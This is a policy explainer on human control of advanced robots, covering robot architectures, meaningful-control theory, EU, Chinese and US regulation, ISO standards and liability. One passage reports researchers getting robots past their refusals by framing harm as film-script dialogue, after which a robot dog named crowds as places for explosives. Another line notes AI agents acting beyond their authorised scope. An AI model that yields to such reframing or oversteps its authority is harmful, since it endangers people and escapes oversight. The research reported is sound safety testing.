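# Keeping advanced robots under human control while they deliver economic benefit

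## Advanced robots, the people around them, and what human control means

A robot is a machine that acts on the physical world under the control of a computer. For most of the field's history, the computer followed a script. An arm in a car plant, for example, welds the same joint thousands of times behind a fence, and the engineer who wrote the script knows where the arm will be at any moment. Advanced robots sense, decide and move with little moment-to-moment human direction, usually using an AI model that has learned from examples. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes them as combining industrial machines, which have little capacity to reason, with AI agents such as chatbots, which have no bodies. The paper concedes that "embodied AI", its name for the field, is partly a marketing label.

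The change matters for control because much of the safety used to come from fencing robots off. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) points out that industrial safety standards assumed that anyone who can map the path of a robot's arm can also limit its danger with a cage or a laser tripwire. A learned model plans its movements on the spot, in a room that is new to it, so nobody can map the path beforehand.

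### The machines in use

The industrial arm is the oldest of these machines and by far the most common in factories. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counted 5 million industrial robots at work in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, with over 600,000 new ones installed that year. The federation's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) puts the value of installations at $16.7 billion, which works out at roughly $30,000 a robot. Most of these robots are not advanced. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research organisation Epoch AI, sets the large majority aside because they run scripts or have a person steering them. Outside manufacturing, companies shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, by the federation's count, including 117,000 for transport and logistics.

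Humanoids, robots with roughly the human shape, are far fewer, but their number is growing much faster. China made more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026, and an official of its industry ministry expected over 100,000 for the whole year, as Global Times (2026) reported. The market researcher IDC put worldwide shipments in the same six months at nearly 25,000, according to Exame's *A China criou um robô de 4 metros que levanta meia tonelada* (2026). Unsold robots, which count as production but not as shipments, may explain the gap, as may a looser definition of "humanoid". IDC's figure is the better guide to how many humanoids do useful work, because IDC also recorded where the machines went. Of those shipped, 69% went to research and education, shows and exhibitions, and government centres that collect training data, which leaves fewer than 8,000 for everything else.

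Prices vary by a factor of more than twenty. The Chinese company Unitree sells its R1 for $4,900, as a product-liability litigator noted on Mondaq in July 2026. Rivière and Denain give $13,500 for Unitree's larger G1 and $130,000 for the Figure 03, from the Californian company Figure. A specialised machine can cost more than any of these. Rivière and Denain estimate $300,000 to $500,000 for Stretch, which only unloads cardboard boxes from containers.

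The main job of other robots is to travel from one place to another. Robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, are spreading. Wheeled robots deliver restaurant meals at about 7 km/h in parts of Japan, and the delivery company Just Eat uses four-legged robots in Britain. Some four-legged models reach 15 km/h and cope with rough ground, but even the best run for only about two hours on a charge. Rivière and Denain give no fleet counts for any of these robots. They describe navigation as the most mature robot skill, though it is still limited to small approved zones, sometimes with people monitoring. Delivery robots occasionally get stuck, sometimes in the middle of the road.

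Advanced robots are still weak at handling objects. A robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Rivière and Denain found robots typically three to ten times slower than people at handling objects, and found little evidence that a skill learned on one object or in one room carries over to the next. A robot from the company DYNA folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. But when Figure sent its humanoids into 30 unfamiliar homes in September 2026 to tidy a living room, fold towels and make beds, they completed the whole task in only 56% of trials, which is too unreliable for a housekeeper. The progress is real, since an otherwise comparable model without the company's pretraining on human behaviour managed 9%. However, these are Figure's own numbers and have not been independently peer reviewed,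 as Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* cautioned.

Factories work around this problem by adapting the surroundings to the robot. BMW put up extra barriers and partitions at its South Carolina plant for an earlier Figure humanoid, which moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts over ten months, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Another humanoid ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human record, but Barez notes that it had a pre-mapped course, its own lane and a support crew. The International Federation of Robotics expects no mass adoption of humanoids as general factory helpers or in private households in the near or medium term.

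### The layers of one robot

A robot that looks like one machine is a stack of parts, often with different owners. NEO, a humanoid for the home, is a good example because its manufacturer, the American company 1X, has described most of the stack. NEO weighs 30 kilograms and can carry 25. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) announced it at $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription. As of May 2026, the factory was running and 1X planned to start delivering to private customers by the end of the year, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*.

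The lowest layer is the body and its motor control. NEO has a soft shell and motors that pull on tendons, and a controller keeps it upright. 1X trained that controller by trial and error in simulation, with randomised friction, mass and sensor noise, so that it would cope with a real floor. A planner turns a coarse command such as "walk left" into a smooth sequence of body poses, and a second program works out the forces needed to follow those poses without falling. 1X's *Redwood Mobility* says the controller takes its commands either from the AI model or from a teleoperator, a distant person who steers the movements directly. This matters for human control because both use the same interface, so a higher layer has to decide who may use it. Other makers have the same layer in another form; Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a single neural network that replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written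 code.

The onboard AI model, which 1X calls Redwood, runs above the controller. It takes in camera images, the positions and forces of the joints, and a coded version of the instruction, and outputs movements for the arms, hands, pelvis and legs together. It has 160 million parameters, which is tiny by chatbot standards, and makes a new prediction about five times a second. 1X's *Redwood AI* (2025) gives these figures for NEO's immediate predecessor. 1X wanted the model on board so that the robot would work in basements and gardens with poor reception.

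In the same design, a large language model on a distant server processes the conversation, extracts what the user wants and sends the robot a string of numbers that represents the goal. A robot that loses its connection could therefore keep moving but could not receive new spoken orders by that path, including an order to stop. In many robots, another company supplies this cloud layer. Figure, for instance, has connected its robots to OpenAI's service to help them keep track of a task.

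Fleet software is the least visible layer. It distributes updates, collects recordings and holds the schedules, so that one operator can run many robots on shared software as a fleet. Jang and colleagues promise that NEO will gain abilities with every update, but a mistake in an update could reach every home at once.

NEO comes with only "basic autonomy", according to 1X's *NEO* product page, and for a chore it does not know, the owner can book a 1X employee, called an "Expert", to guide it remotely. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, the owner sets the time and lets the Expert in by voice or phone, lights at the robot's ears change colour, and the Expert looks through its cameras and steers with a virtual-reality headset. In one early press trial, with a person steering throughout, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water and nearly fell while closing a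 dishwasher. How often owners will need such help is unclear. The litigator on Mondaq puts NEO's autonomy at 60 to 70% but gives no source.

The household that pays $20,000 owns the robot's body. 1X designed the body and the model, sends the updates and employs the Experts, and the onboard computer uses an Nvidia chip, according to the specifications on iFixit. In a factory or a taxi service, one company usually makes the robot and another, the operator, runs it every day with its own staff. The manufacturer of a home robot also does most of the operator's work, while the household controls only the schedule and the list of forbidden rooms, and can refuse an Expert. In other robots, the AI model, the vision chips, the motors and the final assembly may each come from a separate firm, as the litigator on Mondaq points out.

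### Three forms of human control

People can control such a stack by approving each action, by watching and intervening, or by setting limits in advance.

Approval means that the robot waits for a person's permission before acting. In 2026, China's industry ministry proposed a standard that would require the user's explicit confirmation before intimate physical contact, Global Times reported. Approval suits rare and serious acts. People can't approve each movement, because a model like Redwood makes about 300 predictions a minute. In practice, they approve a task or a session, and the robot carries it out without further approval.

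A supervisor, beside the robot or at a distant screen, can watch it and intervene to help or stop it. The supervisor can help by giving advice while the robot still decides and moves by itself (remote assistance), or by driving the robot directly (teleoperation). Often the robot requests the help. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that picks goods from warehouse shelves, calls for a person in the rare cases when it can't pick an item. This is efficient, but it covers only the failures that the robot's software detects. Somebody has to be watching at the right moment to catch the others.

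Limits set in advance don't require anyone to watch the robot while it works. NEO's owner can mark "no go" zones, which The Robot Report lists among the robot's privacy protections, and 1X has blocked cooking for the first owners, according to SMARTmania. BMW's partitions are another example. Barez wants such limits not to depend on the AI model, with zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake that works when the model is wrong. These limits make the robot less useful (it can't clean a bathroom it isn't allowed to enter), and they cover only dangers that somebody foresaw.

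Most real arrangements mix all three, which makes it hard to judge from the number of supervisors or buttons whether people meaningfully control a robot.

### When control is meaningful

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a test of human control with two conditions. The paper grew out of the debate on autonomous weapons. It takes John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people control their own conduct and extends it to whole systems of people and machines.

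One condition of human control, called tracking, is that the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. A rough check is to change the reasons and see whether the behaviour changes too, for example whether the robot acts differently when a child steps into its way. The other condition, called tracing, is that people must be able to trace what the system does back to at least one person among those who designed it or use it. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what may follow, and must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible.

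A robot can meet both conditions without anyone operating or watching it, and can fail both under constant supervision. Suppose a home robot is carrying a full kettle to the table while a supervisor in another city watches on a screen, with a stop button in reach. The software blurs people to protect the family's privacy, so she cannot tell a toddler from an adult bending down. The robot's model has learned to take the shortest route, even if a child is standing on it. Tracking fails because the parents' obvious reason for wanting a detour has no effect on the robot's route. The supervisor started on Monday and knows what to do if the robot falls over, but nobody told her that last night's update changed how it picks routes. The engineers who made the update know the model well but receive no reports from homes, and they assume the supervisor is responsible for what happens there. Her manager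 assumes the engineers are. Tracing also fails, because none of these people both understands the robot's behavior and accepts responsibility for it. The company could still truthfully tell an inspector that every robot has a human supervisor.

The example is invented, but failures of tracking are easy to produce in real machines. Barez and his colleagues gave AI-controlled robots plain instructions to hurt someone, and the robots refused. When the researchers presented the same kind of request as dialogue for a film script, the refusals stopped, and a commercial robot dog identified crowds as good places for an explosive device. If a change of wording removes the restraint, the system was responding to the wording and hardly at all to the reason for the restraint. Such failures can also happen without a hostile user. In 2026, AI agents from several laboratories acted outside the scope their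 developers had authorised.

The account requires a response to the *relevant* human reasons, but it doesn't settle whose reasons prevail when people disagree, which anyone applying it would need to know. For example, the owner may want a chore done, while a visitor doesn't want a camera pointed at her and the manufacturer wants the recording. Both conditions can also be met to different degrees, so a regulator who adopted them would still have to decide how much is enough.

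### Three aims in tension

Those disagreements arise from three goals people have for advanced robots, each reasonable by itself: the robots should injure nobody, bring an economic gain, and not end up under the command of any single party. Perlo and colleagues list accidental and malicious physical harm among the main risks. They expect robots to help people who cannot move easily and to fill jobs in farming and manufacturing as working-age populations shrink. They also warn that owners of capable robots will depend less on workers, that customers may come to depend on those owners, and that the resulting concentration of power could help somebody carry out a coup.

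The first and most visible conflict is between safety and economic gain. Companies must pay every supervisor, and every barrier or pause for approval slows a robot that is already slower than a person. The conflict has limits, since a robot that hurts customers will not earn money for long, but a company under pressure to sell will have to pay for supervision before it pays for an accident.

The gains from robots also tend to be concentrated. SMARTmania explains that each Expert session improves the model that all NEOs share. The company with the most robots in homes should therefore improve its model fastest and find it easiest to sell more. Liu reports in *China’s humanoid robots have been taking over the global market* that Chinese companies already accounted for 90% of humanoid shipments in 2025.

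The least obvious conflict is between safety and the wish that no single party command all the robots. If an update turns out to be dangerous, the safest arrangement is one control center that can halt or correct every robot within minutes. But whoever runs that center, or breaks into it, can also give every robot orders. Splitting the power among several parties guards against that abuse but slows the response to a dangerous update.

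## What the law requires of robots today in the EU, China and the United States

Regulators mostly apply general rules for machines, workplaces and consumer goods that were written before advanced robots existed. These rules cover injuries in detail but barely address who may command a robot. The European Union has gone furthest in setting duties for machines that learn and move by themselves, but companies don't have to meet them until 20 January 2027. China plans nine mandatory standards for humanoids but has not drafted them yet. The United States has no federal safety standard specifically for humanoids.

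### The EU's Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets the health and safety requirements that a manufacturer must meet before selling a machine in the EU. It replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, but robots that reached the market lawfully under the directive may stay on sale. The manufacturer must assess the risks, design out the hazards it can, add protection against the rest, and use warnings only for dangers that these measures can't remove.

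The regulation excludes road vehicles, including robotaxis, and machines specially built for the military or the police. It also excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them. A robot vacuum cleaner is plainly an appliance, but it is impossible to tell from the text whether a 30-kilogram humanoid that does the laundry is one too. If it is, its manufacturer would have to meet the radio-equipment rules and the general product safety rules, which have no comparable provisions on remote supervision. Regulators would do well to settle this before many such robots reach European homes.

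The newest requirements concern machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". Before selling such a machine, the manufacturer must include in its risk assessment the hazards it can foresee from the intended evolution of that behaviour. In use, the control system must keep the robot within its defined task and movement space. It must also prevent the robot or a person from changing settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even while the robot is learning. People must be able to correct the robot at all times to keep it safe.

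These duties suit a warehouse robot, which has one job and one floor plan. A home humanoid does whatever tasks its owner gives it. Its manufacturer could define the task as "housework" and the movement space as "the home", so the limit would rule out very little.

The robot must also keep records. Software that performs a safety function must store data on its safety-related decisions for a year, and a log of interventions and new versions of safety software must be kept for five years after each upload. After an accident, an inspector could find out which version was running and who had changed it. However, the regulation gives only national authorities access to these records, on a reasoned request and only to check whether the machine conforms. An injured visitor or an insurer needs another legal route to obtain them.

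For most machines, manufacturers can carry out the conformity assessment themselves. An outside body has to take part only if a component with self-evolving behaviour uses machine learning to ensure a safety function, and it checks only that component. Suppose a humanoid's learned model decides how to carry a kettle across the kitchen, while a separate conventional sensor stops the arm when a person comes close. The sensor performs the safety function, so no outside body has to examine the model. The rule gives manufacturers a reason to build the kind of independent limit that Barez recommends, but the model, which makes most of the robot's decisions, may reach the market after being assessed only by the manufacturer.

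The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear which robots its special rules cover. If the term covers only machines that keep learning by themselves after sale, the rules exclude a model that changes only when its maker sends an update, such as 1X's Redwood. If it covers any behaviour a machine has learned from data, the rules apply to nearly every advanced robot. The word "self" supports the narrow reading, but the purpose of the rules supports the broad one, since a model that no longer changes can still do something unexpected in an unfamiliar room.

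Updates raise a similar problem. A "substantial modification" is a change after the sale that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that creates or increases a danger, and that calls for new protective measures. Rebuilding a robot's arm can easily meet this definition, but a manufacturer that planned monthly updates can argue that none of them does, however much they alter the robot's behaviour. Its original risk assessment then has to cover all of them.

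### What the regulation expects of a supervisor

The regulation sets separate rules for autonomous mobile machinery, mobile machines that perform all their essential safety functions in their working area without a person's permanent involvement. Such a machine must either stay in an enclosed zone surrounded by guards or protective devices, or carry devices that detect people, pets and other obstacles, and some machines will need both.

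"Where relevant", the machine must also have a supervisory function, which the regulation defines as remote, non-permanent surveillance through a device that receives information or alerts and can give limited orders. The supervisor must get a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and position, and an alert when an unforeseen or dangerous situation has arisen or is about to. The function may allow the supervisor only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The machine must not be able to operate when this function is inactive.

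The regulation doesn't require a supervisor to watch one robot continuously, and it sets no ratio of supervisors to robots. Its ergonomics rules direct manufacturers to avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. These rules seem to favour supervisors who wait for alerts. But software may not reliably raise alerts in "unforeseen" situations, because its designers didn't foresee them.

A home robot could fail the duty to provide a complete and accurate view if its privacy blur hides a toddler. The manufacturer would then have to protect the family's privacy another way, such as with a simple outline that shows a person's size and position but not their face.

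Two of the rules produce odd results if a manufacturer follows them literally. The supervisor may give orders only while the protective devices work and the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through a camera. Stopping is one of those orders, so a broken camera would disable the remote stop when somebody might need it. The obvious remedy is for the robot to stop by itself when the picture fails. The ban on operating without an active supervisory function is also a problem for robots such as NEO, which should keep working when the connection drops. Its maker would have to argue that remote supervision isn't "relevant" in a home, and the regulation contains no test for that.

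The limited orders a supervisor may give also exclude teleoperation. A person who guides a machine by remote control counts as its driver and has other duties. A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control, or if the machine receives a stop signal, detects a fault in a safety-related part, or gets no validation signal within a set time. When a NEO owner books an Expert to guide the robot through a chore, the robot would pass from the rules on autonomous machines to those on remote-controlled ones, then back an hour later. An autonomous machine must keep performing its safety functions even when a supervisor gives it orders, so restarting the robot can't switch off its obstacle detection.

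In the regulation, "operator" means any individual who installs, runs, cleans, repairs or moves the machine. A company that runs a fleet of robots has few duties under the regulation unless it also makes, imports or sells the robots.

### Human oversight and the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. The supplier must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with oversight measures that match its risks, autonomy and setting. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must know that people tend to trust machines too readily. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something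 similar.

This comes close to meeting Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, which requires somebody to understand the system and accept responsibility for it. It does less to meet their tracking condition, because a robot with a good stop button can still fail to respond to a child in its way until somebody presses the button.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers the design of high-risk systems. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Employers must also inform the affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

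The AI Act's high-risk rules do not yet apply to robots, and most of them will never apply to machinery in their current form. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. It also moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, a list of product laws. The Act's high-risk duties apply alongside the product law for products in Section A, but only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly to products in Section B, chiefly those on classification, real-world testing and the Act's own amendment and review.

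The European Commission must instead add the requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers from the Parliament and the Council. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's core requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, as well as its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until machinery standards on AI exist, authorities will presume that a manufacturer's AI conforms if the manufacturer follows the standards written for the AI Act, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains.

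The argument for the move is that manufacturers avoid a double assessment. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that studies occupational risks in Europe, gives the example of an anti-collision device that uses AI. Its maker would have had to assess the device under the AI Act and then the complete machine under the Machinery Regulation. With one set of rules, it needs only one assessment. The saving is real but probably modest, because the AI Act already allowed companies to cover AI risks in their existing risk and quality management, according to the recitals of the amending regulation.

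Trade unions have reason to object, because workers had a finished text and now have only a commitment to write new rules. EUROGIP cautions that the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain. The Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act within two months, and the Machinery Regulation would then have no substitute for the high-risk rules in August 2028. The list of articles to carry over also omits Article 26, which requires employers to appoint competent people with authority and to inform workers' representatives. EU workplace safety law limits the damage by separately requiring employers to train workers and consult them about new technology, but it is much less specific about who may overrule an AI system.

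Classification may matter more than either argument. AI in a machine is generally high-risk only if it is a safety component or the product itself, and the machinery rules also require an outside assessment. The undefined phrase "self-evolving" may therefore decide both whether an outsider checks a robot's model and whether Article 14's successor applies to it. The amending regulation also clarified that AI intended only for convenience, user assistance or better performance doesn't fulfil a safety function. A component still counts as a safety component if its failure endangers people, so a regulator who wanted to bring a humanoid's main model under the rules would first have to show that the model meets that test.

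### China's standards

China's rules for humanoids exist mostly as plans. On 28 February 2026, a technical committee under the industry ministry released a "standard system", a plan of the standards the country intends to write. Its six parts cover basic terms, computing, limbs, complete machines, applications, safety and ethics. More than 120 research institutions, companies and industrial users helped to develop it, according to Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026). According to ECNS's *Humanoid robotics making big strides* (2026), the founder of Unitree is a vice-chair of the committee, so companies that will have to follow the standards are helping to write them. These companies know the machines best, but they also benefit from rules that their own models already meet.

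In August, the ministry published a draft guide with a goal of at least 100 key standards by 2028 (周, 2026, *国家人形机器人产业标准体系建设指南将公开征求意*). Some or all of these standards may not be binding, because many Chinese national standards are voluntary. The voluntary ones carry the prefix GB/T.

On 2 December, the ministry announced a consultation on plans for nine compulsory standards for humanoids. One covers ethical design, and the other eight include electrical and mechanical safety. The public could comment from 3 to 9 December, according to 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*. The consultation was about whether to start the work, so manufacturers have no final text to comply with. 72news.ru's *Китай решил запретить роботам вызывать у людей эмоциональную зависимость* (2026), citing the Russian news agency RIA Novosti, says each standard will take 18 months to draft. If drafting starts in early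 2027, it would finish around the middle of 2028, and companies would normally get some time to adapt after that.

The ethics standard is the only one of the nine whose intended content has become public in any detail. A robot would have to identify itself as a robot whenever it is on, and users could turn off its emotional mode with one touch. Biometric data would have to be encrypted, and all of a robot's data would have to be irreversibly erased when it is scrapped. The standard would define responsibilities for developers, manufacturers, operators, regulators and recyclers, Global Times reported. Some duties are easy to assign, such as erasing the data of a scrapped robot, which the recycler is the last to handle. Others are harder. If the manufacturer of a home robot also runs its remote assistance, the drafters will have to decide in which role it must delete the recordings.

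Each robot would also need a unique, tamper-proof identifier, and China is further along with this requirement. In May, the committee launched a platform that gives every humanoid a 29-character code identifying its country, company, model and individual unit. More than 28,000 humanoids already had one by then. udn's *中國2.8萬台機器人拿到「身分證」 出廠到報廢全鏈條管理* quotes a senior official of the standards institute behind the platform, who complained that after an accident or an algorithm update, nobody could clearly tell which party was responsible for what.

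In November, the ministry proposed extending codes to robots of every kind. Under the draft, which CFi.CN's *工信部发文，事关机器人* (2026) summarises, the manufacturer must mark each robot with a code in digital, human-readable and machine-readable forms before it leaves the factory. The code must last for the robot's whole life and be impossible to alter or erase. Within 20 working days of marking a robot, the manufacturer must file the code on a central platform, and it is responsible for the entry's accuracy. For robots already sold, it must register its own serial numbers. Comments closed on 5 December. ITHome's *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见，全品类机器人“一机一码* (2026) notes that the coding standard is formally voluntary but becomes binding in practice once a government measure refers to it.

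A code like this reliably identifies the manufacturer, which would help an investigator who finds a damaged robot in the street and makes a recall much easier. The 29 characters do not identify the operator, the current software version or the supervisor on duty, so an investigator would still need other records to learn who was in charge at the time.

### The United States

In American workplaces, the employer is mainly responsible for safety. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep the workplace free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that enforces the act, also has general standards on guarding moving parts and on isolating machines from their power before maintenance. OSHA has no specific standard for robots, and employers don't need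 its approval to put a humanoid on the factory floor.

To penalise an employer under the general duty, OSHA must show that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard and that there was a feasible way to reduce it. This is fairly easy for an arm that can crush a hand, but harder for a new kind of failure, such as a learned model that misjudges a doorway after an update, because the industry has little shared experience of it. More than twenty states run their own workplace safety programmes for private employers. These programmes must protect workers at least as well as the federal one and may go further.

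The US Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall of a dangerous home robot. Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers must report to it within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably suggests a defect could create a substantial hazard. But the commission doesn't approve products before sale and has no mandatory standard for household humanoids, so the first owners depend heavily on the manufacturer's own testing. A cleaner whom a family employs directly has less protection than a factory worker beside the same robot, because OSHA does not apply its rules to private households that hire someone for ordinary domestic work.

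US state law adds few requirements that apply before an accident. Many states have rules for small delivery robots on pavements, which typically limit their weight and speed, but these rules do not apply to a household humanoid that never leaves the house. State courts handle most injury claims.

The robot bills before Congress in 2026 would not fill these gaps. Most concern Chinese suppliers. The GUARD Act aims to keep out robots from adversarial countries that security agencies consider a threat (Ripon Advance, *GUARD Act offered by Moolenaar, Obernolte targets robot imports*, 2026). A House subcommittee held a hearing on it in July. That month, the House also passed a bill to bar the military from using Chinese robots (Chen, *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies*, 2026). The American Security Robotics Act would stop federal agencies from buying or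 operating such robots, but consumers and private companies could still do so (Fox News, *US targets Chinese robots over security fears*).

The National Commission on Robotics Act is the closest to a general policy. It would set up a temporary commission of 18 members to advise on keeping the country's technological lead and attracting investment, and to inform later legislation, according to FedScoop's *House lawmakers lay groundwork to create robotics commission*. Even if it passed, binding safety rules would be years away. None of these bills would require a supervisor, an emergency stop or a safety test for an American-made robot. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

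### International standards

Engineers in all three markets consult standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies. Its standards are voluntary, but the law often gives companies a reason to follow them. In the EU, a product that meets a standard the Commission has formally recognised is presumed to satisfy the matching legal requirements. In the United States, OSHA can use a standard as evidence that an industry recognised a hazard.

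ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. ISO published a new edition in 2025, with one part on the robot and another on its integration into a workplace. The standard excludes consumer products, service robots that the public can reach, and medical, military and police robots. Much of it can apply to a humanoid that sorts parts in a factory, but it was developed mainly for robot arms bolted in place.

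ISO 13482 dates from 2014 and covers personal care robots, including mobile servants, machines that help people move, and machines that carry them. It excludes industrial and medical robots, toys, flying and water-borne robots, military robots and anything that travels faster than 20 km/h. ISO has been revising it to cover service robots more broadly. A home humanoid fits the scope of ISO 13482 better than that of ISO 10218, though the 2014 text was finished long before anyone offered humanoids to households.

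Two-legged robots create a problem that neither standard was written to solve. The Machinery Regulation requires an ordinary machine to cut power to its motors after a normal stop. A humanoid without power falls over, and it may fall on the person who pressed the button. The regulation permits a stop with the power on if the machine monitors and maintains the stopped state, and it separately requires machines to be stable enough not to fall. A detailed standard would have to set out how manufacturers should reconcile these duties in a robot that stands only because its motors keep correcting its balance.

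ISO 25785-1 is meant to be that standard. It covers industrial mobile robots that must actively balance, on legs or on wheels. It is still a draft, so no manufacturer can yet certify a robot to a final version. It also doesn't cover robots in homes, where there are children and no safety officer. ECNS reported in March that no humanoid standard had become dominant worldwide, and quoted a Chinese executive who expected his country to help shape the international ones. If China finishes its mandatory mechanical standard first, manufacturers everywhere may design to it because it is available.

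### Who must do what, and by when

| Date | Who | Duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Employers in the United States | Keep workplaces free from recognised serious hazards, including those from robots | In force |
| Now | Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers in the United States | Report a potentially dangerous defect in a consumer robot within 24 hours | In force |
| 20 January 2027 | Manufacturers that sell machines in the EU | Meet the Machinery Regulation, with a supervisory function where relevant and an outside check of self-evolving safety components | Adopted |
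| 2 August 2028 | European Commission | Have delegated acts in application that add the AI Act's requirements, including human oversight, to the Machinery Regulation | Deadline adopted, content still to come |
| 2 August 2028 | Manufacturers of machines with high-risk AI in the EU | Meet the requirements in those delegated acts | Depends on the Commission |
| When the measure takes effect | Robot manufacturers in China | Give each robot a permanent code before it leaves the factory and file it within 20 working days | Draft, comments closed 5 December 2026 |
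| About mid-2028, if work starts in early 2027 | Drafters of China's nine mandatory humanoid standards | Finish the texts, including the responsibilities of developers, manufacturers, operators, regulators and recyclers | Proposal to start work |
| No fixed date | ISO | Finish ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots that must balance | Draft |

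## Naming who answers for a robot, and making them pay for harm

Most of the duties in the table above apply before a robot hurts anybody. After an injury, liability law decides who pays and what the victim has to prove. A sound arrangement ensures that every harm has an accountable person, meaning a named individual or company that must answer for it in law. It also avoids blaming a supervisor who could not have prevented the harm. These aims conflict because the easiest person to name is usually whoever was watching the robot.

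### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody can justly be held responsible. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. An ordinary machine's manual describes how the machine will behave, so a user who follows the manual can predict what the machine will do and is responsible for it. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible. But nobody can write such a manual for a machine that changes its own rules while in use.

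One of Matthias's examples is a robot pet that learns to gallop because galloping saves battery power, and then runs into a small child. The parents did not choose the gallop, and the manufacturer did not program it. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap that traditional ideas cannot close.

Matthias's argument is stronger about blame than about payment. The manufacturer could not have predicted the gallop, but it could have predicted that a robot free to change its gait might one day hit a child, and it could have limited the robot's speed. In a note on another example, a learning lift, Matthias conceded that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without properly advertising its dangers, but he set this aside as a different point. He also treated moral and legal responsibility together for most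 of the paper, but the law can make a company compensate the child even if nobody deserves blame.

The gap is also narrower for many of today's robots than for the pet. Asaro (2016) pointed out in *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents* that engineers can still test a model that has finished learning, but prediction becomes much harder if a system keeps learning after release. 1X, for instance, decides when Redwood's behaviour changes, because it issues the updates. The litigator on Mondaq describes the Figure 03 as learning in real time. If that is accurate, the Figure 03 would be much closer to Matthias's pet.

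### The moral crumple zone

The public often blames someone for an accident even when nobody clearly deserves it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame despite having had little control over the system. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

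During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, control room staff shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. Elish points out that the room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so the staff had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also chosen not to shut the reactor down, even though a pipe at the root of the accident had caused trouble for weeks.

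Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board, after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew about the icing and had begun to replace the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft. The autopilot had worked correctly by its certification standards, which only required it to give the pilots a specified time to take over, so the pilots were the only part of the system that could officially have failed.

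In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. The software had misidentified the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but prosecutors never charged Uber.

Blame does not always fall this way. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the manufacturer took the blame. Elish attributes this partly to timing, since the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. The technicians also had no way to know the machine had malfunctioned except from patients who reported pain.

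Elish studied press coverage and public attitudes rather than court judgments, and she chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how often it happens. The people in those cases were partly at fault, but their employers had asked them to wait for hours and then take over within seconds, which people do badly.

A fair rule would make a supervisor personally answerable only if she had the information, time, training and authority to prevent the harm and failed to use them. If she lacked any of these, the company that designed her job should be answerable instead. A company that wants to share the blame with its supervisors would then have to equip them properly first.

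### Britain's division of roles for self-driving vehicles

The United Kingdom's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* applies a similar idea to road vehicles, giving companies defined roles and protecting the person in the driving seat.

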